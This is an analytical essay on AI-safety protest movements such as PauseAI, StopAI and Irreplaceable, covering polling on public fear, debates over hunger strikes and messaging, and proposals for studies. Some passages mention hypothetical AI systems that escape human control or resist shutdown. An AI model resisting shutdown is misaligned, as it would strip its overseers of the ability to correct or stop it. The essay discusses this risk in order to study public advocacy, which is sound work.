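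The blockades and the hunger strike of November can't have caused opinions that pollsters recorded in September. In 2023, almost half of Americans were already concerned about AI ending humanity, and YouGov (2025) found that the share had risen since March of that year.

Broader opinions changed little. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 63 per cent in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), 71 per cent in May (YouGov, 2026) and 64 per cent in late September (the AP-NORC poll). The polls offered different answer options, so small differences between them aren't meaningful, but a sudden national change of mind should be visible. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also changed little between March and September. The events of September may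 have strengthened a specific fear without much changing people's overall view of AI, as happened with data centres earlier in the year.

The effects of events that fell within days of one another cannot be separated by date, and the sources were not independent. Protesters repeat what companies have said about the danger, and reporters covering protests look up the companies' warnings. Protest might also have encouraged employees to speak out. If so, protest would have affected the public through Coxon and others like him, and it could account for some of the concern among people who had never heard of StopAI.

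Pollsters seem not to have asked people about AI protesters, or whether they connected the protesters with their own worries about AI. Annenberg's full list of questions has none about protesters, and Ortutay and Sanders mention none in the AP-NORC poll. Change Research measured opinions of Google, TikTok and OpenAI but reported none of PauseAI or StopAI. Fortune did illustrate its AP-NORC story, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), with a photograph of a small group of protesters holding up signs outside New York's City Hall, so readers saw activists alongside the public's worries.

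A better survey would not be difficult to design. Annenberg interviewed half its summer sample from 16 to 28 June and the other half from 7 to 19 July. If a large protest fell between two such rounds, researchers could compare answers from before and after it, ideally with extra interviews in the host city. They would first ask what people would tell a friend about AI, then where they had heard it, and only then whether they had seen anything about the protest. If loss of control came up more often in the second round, and mainly among people who had seen coverage of the protest, that would be reasonable evidence that the protest had made people think of it, provided no company had issued a warning in the same fortnight.

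## What do activists and their critics say protest should make salient?

People who fear that AI could escape human control disagree about whether and how to protest. Some think that any protest makes a serious technical argument look like the obsession of cranks. Others think nobody will take the argument seriously until someone goes on hunger strike or gets arrested for it. They also disagree about whether to open with extinction or with electricity bills, layoffs and children. The evidence for most of these claims is thin, though researchers could test many of them fairly easily.

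### Does protest cost experts their credibility?

Some critics of protest share the protesters' fear. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued in September 2025 that the AI safety field had real public support and credibility with experts, and that a popular movement would put both at risk. Because few people know the technical arguments, Leicht expected protesters' actions to shape what everyone else thinks of the field, and careful researchers to suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters".

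Another critic agrees with PauseAI's goal and likes the members they have met, but thinks activists in general have a reputation for damaging paintings, blocking roads and lying about their opponents. PauseAI does none of this, but the critic worries that its placards and slogans still give it the same reputation.

A British PauseAI protester replied that the group deliberately borrows Extinction Rebellion's look because it makes the point of the event obvious and produces better pictures. Politicians, the protester added, sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if an issue is so important. The protester also argued that many influential people privately fear AI but would suffer socially for admitting it, and that every article about a protest helps make the subject more prominent.

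Some experts do seem to expect association with protesters to hurt them. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, says that people like Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, keep some distance from the group to protect a middle-ground position. That is evidence of what experts expect, not of what the public thinks. The argument has also weakened since Leicht made it, because a protester's costume can't easily discredit a warning that people inside the AI companies are also giving. In September 2026, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down".

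Leicht's point about public support is harder to answer. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Leicht attributes to their belief that the opposition was genuine. If funders had built that opposition, the AI industry's allies could have dismissed it as fake. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned on child abuse material. But this is mainly an objection to funding, and a man on hunger strike doesn't look like he is acting for a foundation, even if he looks foolish to some people.

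*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues the opposite, that even the most ingenious policy possible under present politics would be as ineffective as "a spiderweb trying to stop a Boeing 747". On this view, experts will have nothing useful to negotiate until a pause becomes thinkable.

### Lawful protest with a controlled message

PauseAI protests but keeps tight control over how its members do so. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, who says the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. He wants to avoid the party divisions that formed around climate change "at all costs".

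A precise demand can attract people whom a general protest would put off. Sloan joined July's Stop the AI Race march because it made a single conditional demand, and would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD". That is one person's account, but it fits Holly Elmore's remark, also in Transformer, that her group's protests are often so small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

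Controlled messages can also be too mild or too clever. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) complained about the signs at the November demonstration against recursive self-improvement. One read "What did METR see?", which means nothing to anyone who hasn't heard of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Another, addressed to Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only self-improvement. Tadepalli thought a reporter would see "a family squabble" and wonder why anyone should find it urgent.

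The reporters don't seem to have seen it that way, since Mission Local and KQED both explained why the protesters were afraid. But Tadepalli is right about the signs, because a stranger can't learn anything about AI from a photograph of an in-joke.

### What is the point of getting arrested or going hungry?

For StopAI and the hunger strikers, personal sacrifice is part of the message. Someone who goes without food for 30 days, as Guido Reichstadter did in 2025, presumably believes the message, whereas holding a sign for an hour takes little commitment. Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* quoted him on the ninth day accusing AI companies of "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

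Michaël Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He said that to pressure a company, you have to get attention by coming back every day and "actually being annoying". Breaking the law can also move the argument into a courtroom. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) quotes StopAI's prediction that its trial would be the first in which "a jury of normal people" heard about the extinction threat.

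One critic of the 2025 hunger strikes, who also expects AI to kill everyone by default, objected that a striker's suffering shows the public only that somebody is very frightened, when people need to hear that many scientists share that fear, and why. The critic also thought that a hunger strike needs a target who could plausibly give in and would look like a villain for refusing. Trazzi replied that he was asking DeepMind only to say it would halt if everyone else did, and that it would give up little by saying so.

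The objection applies more strongly to some of Elliot Callender's conditions in 2026. Wes Davis reports that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI and to spend at least 80 per cent of its "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty. No company would agree to that because of one person's hunger strike. His request for a warning label was far easier to grant.

A commenter on the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* expected the 2025 strike to get attention almost entirely from people who already agreed with the strikers. That was too pessimistic, since Business Insider and the Telegraph both covered the strikes. The critic's point about information has held up better. Readers learned why the strikers were afraid when a reporter explained it, and the fasting helped only by giving the reporter a reason to come.

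Disruptive activists might also help moderate ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can raise an issue's profile so that "all boats rise", or tarnish the whole movement, particularly if someone turns violent. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit, but only if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. That condition is a serious problem for PauseAI, which shares a cause, a city and part of its history with StopAI, and has a similar name.

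### Is talk of extinction itself the problem?

Some critics object to the message regardless of the tactic. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory algorithms, has dismissed existential risk as corporate-funded junk science. It is partly concerned that remote dangers draw attention away from present ones, though Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in their experiments. The charge of corporate funding is also hard to reconcile with protesters chaining company doors shut.

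A more worrying criticism came from within StopAI. The group used to carry a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", and StopAI (2025) headed a press release with the chant "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" Late that year a co-founder disappeared after a violent dispute with the group's new leader. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to StopAI, described it as a mental health crisis and asked activists to stop saying AI may kill everyone by 2027. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser, told Morgan she believed anxiety about catastrophe had led to the disappearance.

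The new leader, known as Yakko, had already begun to broaden the message. He told a student newspaper that he felt obliged to warn people but that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kaufmyn said the group now talks about weapons, surveillance, resource use and jobs as well as extinction.

One man's crisis is weak evidence of how a slogan affects the public, and it is unreasonable to ask people who believe the danger is real to hide it. But they can warn of the danger without giving a date. Activists would lose very little by agreeing to Ellen's request, and a date would embarrass them if it passed uneventfully.

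StopAI's change also shows that a group can choose its tactics separately from its message, for example by blocking a door to protest water use or marching quietly about extinction risk.

### Extinction first

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years, wants people to say what they believe. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. They will treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if the speaker does, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

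Confidence probably does help, but it doesn't supply a reason. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) criticised a MIRI advertisement for asserting that superintelligence threatens everything we love without defining the word or explaining the threat. The video gets viewers to agree that extinction would be bad, which they already thought. Such an advertisement adds little for the many Americans who have heard the warning but not the argument behind it.

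The best argument for putting extinction first comes from a campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI and at first believed the opposite. The campaigner had expected people who joined over other issues to worry about extinction later, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art to share its material, nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

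The campaigner now thinks activists should put extinction first in everything, including protests prompted by something smaller. When PauseAI accused DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, protesters gave extinction as a main reason to care in their signs, speeches and even a comic sketch. The evidence is one group's experience, and that group may simply have been bad at recruiting artists, but most participants in this debate have less evidence to offer.

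### Starting from bills, jobs and children

Irreplaceable plans to work in the opposite order. According to its *Our Plan*, the group will spend 2026 building a base of supporters from people angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. It plans to bring unions, parents, nurses and faith leaders together in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028 and push in 2029 for federal law that includes "a hard line against catastrophic risk". The group's home page lists three demands, "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", with existential risk under the last.

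The most specific evidence for this approach is a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. The post concludes that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. Willingness to act differs from salience, so the low score for extinction doesn't show that people who read about it forgot or disbelieved it.

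The post's other comparison is between the 300 people at PauseAI's London march in February and the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is weaker because signing a petition takes only a minute. However, the petition did stop the project, and no march against superintelligence has stopped one.

Supporters of coalitions expect attention to move from one danger to another. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, news coverage first dealt with children and harmful posts. Once a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, attention turned to how companies design their platforms, and the law that followed covered far more than the original harm. Waging Nonviolence (2025) similarly recommends that AI safety campaigners tell stories that link local disputes to global ones, for example by connecting the Hollywood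 writers' strike to walkouts by technology workers.

But in the Russell case, people only had to move from one thing a platform did to another, which is a much smaller step than moving from a water bill to an AI system that resists shutdown.

Coalitions are also divided. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides, because construction unions build the data centres that other workers oppose. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people who understood the situation poorly would overwhelm an alliance, and gave data centres' water use as an example.

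### What a wider coalition does to coverage

A coalition protest may bring more news about AI's dangers, but a smaller share of that news may be about loss of control. Suppose a protest only about loss of control leads to 20 news stories, of which 12 (60 per cent) explain that danger, while a coalition protest leads to 100 stories, of which 15 (15 per cent) explain it.

If the coalition multiplies coverage by five, the share of stories that explain loss of control can fall to a fifth of what it was, here 12 per cent, before the number of such stories drops. Even if the share stays above 12 per cent, loss of control may rank lower among the attributes covered, because stories about jobs and bills have multiplied faster.

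The October walkout suggests that extinction can take up a smaller share of the news coverage than of the organisers' own material. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, from National Nurses United to Stop the AI Race, and quotes several AI company employees on extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The signs KQED quoted were about water and unelected technology companies.

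Other coalitions emphasise issues further from loss of control. The New York organisers of September's *Unplug AI Week of Action* advertised their rally at OpenAI's offices as a protest about utility bills, pollution, jobs and the climate. But a broad alliance can still put human control first. Teachers, actors and Christian leaders joined PauseAI in signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration at *Say No To Reckless AI*, which also claims a broad coalition, begins with human control, an off-switch and a ban on systems that resist shutdown. It is harder, though, for a coalition to agree on what protesters will write on their own signs than to agree on a declaration.

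A narrow message doesn't guarantee narrow coverage. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI-generated coverage of the March protest against the AI race showed a woman with pink hair shouting in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what activists want. If they want AI development to slow down, a cancelled data centre helps whatever the neighbours' reasons were. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But the reasons matter a lot if activists want a treaty on self-improving AI, because a company can recycle its water, pay for its own electricity and satisfy the neighbours without making its models any safer. Leicht makes the same point about politicians, who can respond to a vague demand for AI regulation with rules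 that do nothing about loss of control.

Choosing a message for its effect also raises a question of honesty. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter from a critic outside the movement, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while deeply disagreeing with them. It criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. The criticism is fair when an activist who fears superintelligence talks only about water because water scored 100 in a survey, but it does not apply to a nurse who protests about hospital jobs because she is worried about them.

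### Lessons from the protests against modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, because no disaster had shown the crops were dangerous, but they still won. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and in 1999 European governments in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

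The campaign against GM crops included small, odd protests. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The campaign still succeeded, so eccentric protesters aren't always fatal to a cause. But it also had help that AI activists can't arrange, including mad cow disease, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and Green parties in government.

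A researcher who has taken part in AI protests studied the anti-GM campaign for lessons. The main advice on messages is to talk about injustice instead of risk. The slogan "10% chance of extinction is too high" doesn't name anyone to blame, whereas anti-GM protesters targeted Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". AI activists could point out that company leaders admit the danger and carry on, or that a handful of executives are deciding for everyone. The researcher advises against blaming an "arms race" because that doesn't identify anyone responsible.

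The advice deserves some caution. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about 10 hours on research into social movements, and admits to being less confident about the lessons for AI. The study also recommends artists as natural allies, but PauseAI failed to recruit them.

As a theme, injustice has the advantage that it can connect extinction and water. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that every harm from AI has the same source, the companies. A story about executives gambling with other people's lives mentions the danger and links it to the companies instead of to the person in the robot costume. The drawback is that someone who objects mainly to billionaires controlling superintelligence might be content for a government to build it.

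### Where the positions predict different results

Researchers could test the respectability argument by giving people a report on a hunger strike, a report on a lawful march, or neither, followed by a warning from a scientist who has never protested. If Leicht is right, readers of the hunger strike report should trust the scientist less. The strikers would expect those readers to think the danger more serious. Both could happen, so researchers would need to ask about trust in the scientist and about the seriousness of the danger.

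The dispute over radical flanks depends on whether people can tell radical and moderate groups apart. A pollster could ask, before and after the next blockade, whether PauseAI and StopAI are the same organisation. Support for PauseAI should fall after the blockade mainly among people who confuse the two.

The most useful study of the message would follow people who joined Irreplaceable over bills or layoffs and ask them every six months what worries them about AI. The coalition's supporters predict that more and more of the answers will mention loss of control, but the former PauseAI campaigner's experience suggests that this mostly won't happen. Coders could also compare coverage of Irreplaceable's walkouts with coverage of Stop the AI Race's marches in the same outlets, measuring both the number of explanations of loss of control and their share of the coverage.

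Soares's claim would be the easiest to test. Actors could deliver the same warning confidently or apologetically, with and without two sentences on how AI might escape control. If confidence is what matters, adding the two sentences should make little difference. If rcc is right, people who hear the confident warning without them will be as unsure as before about why anyone expects AI to kill them.
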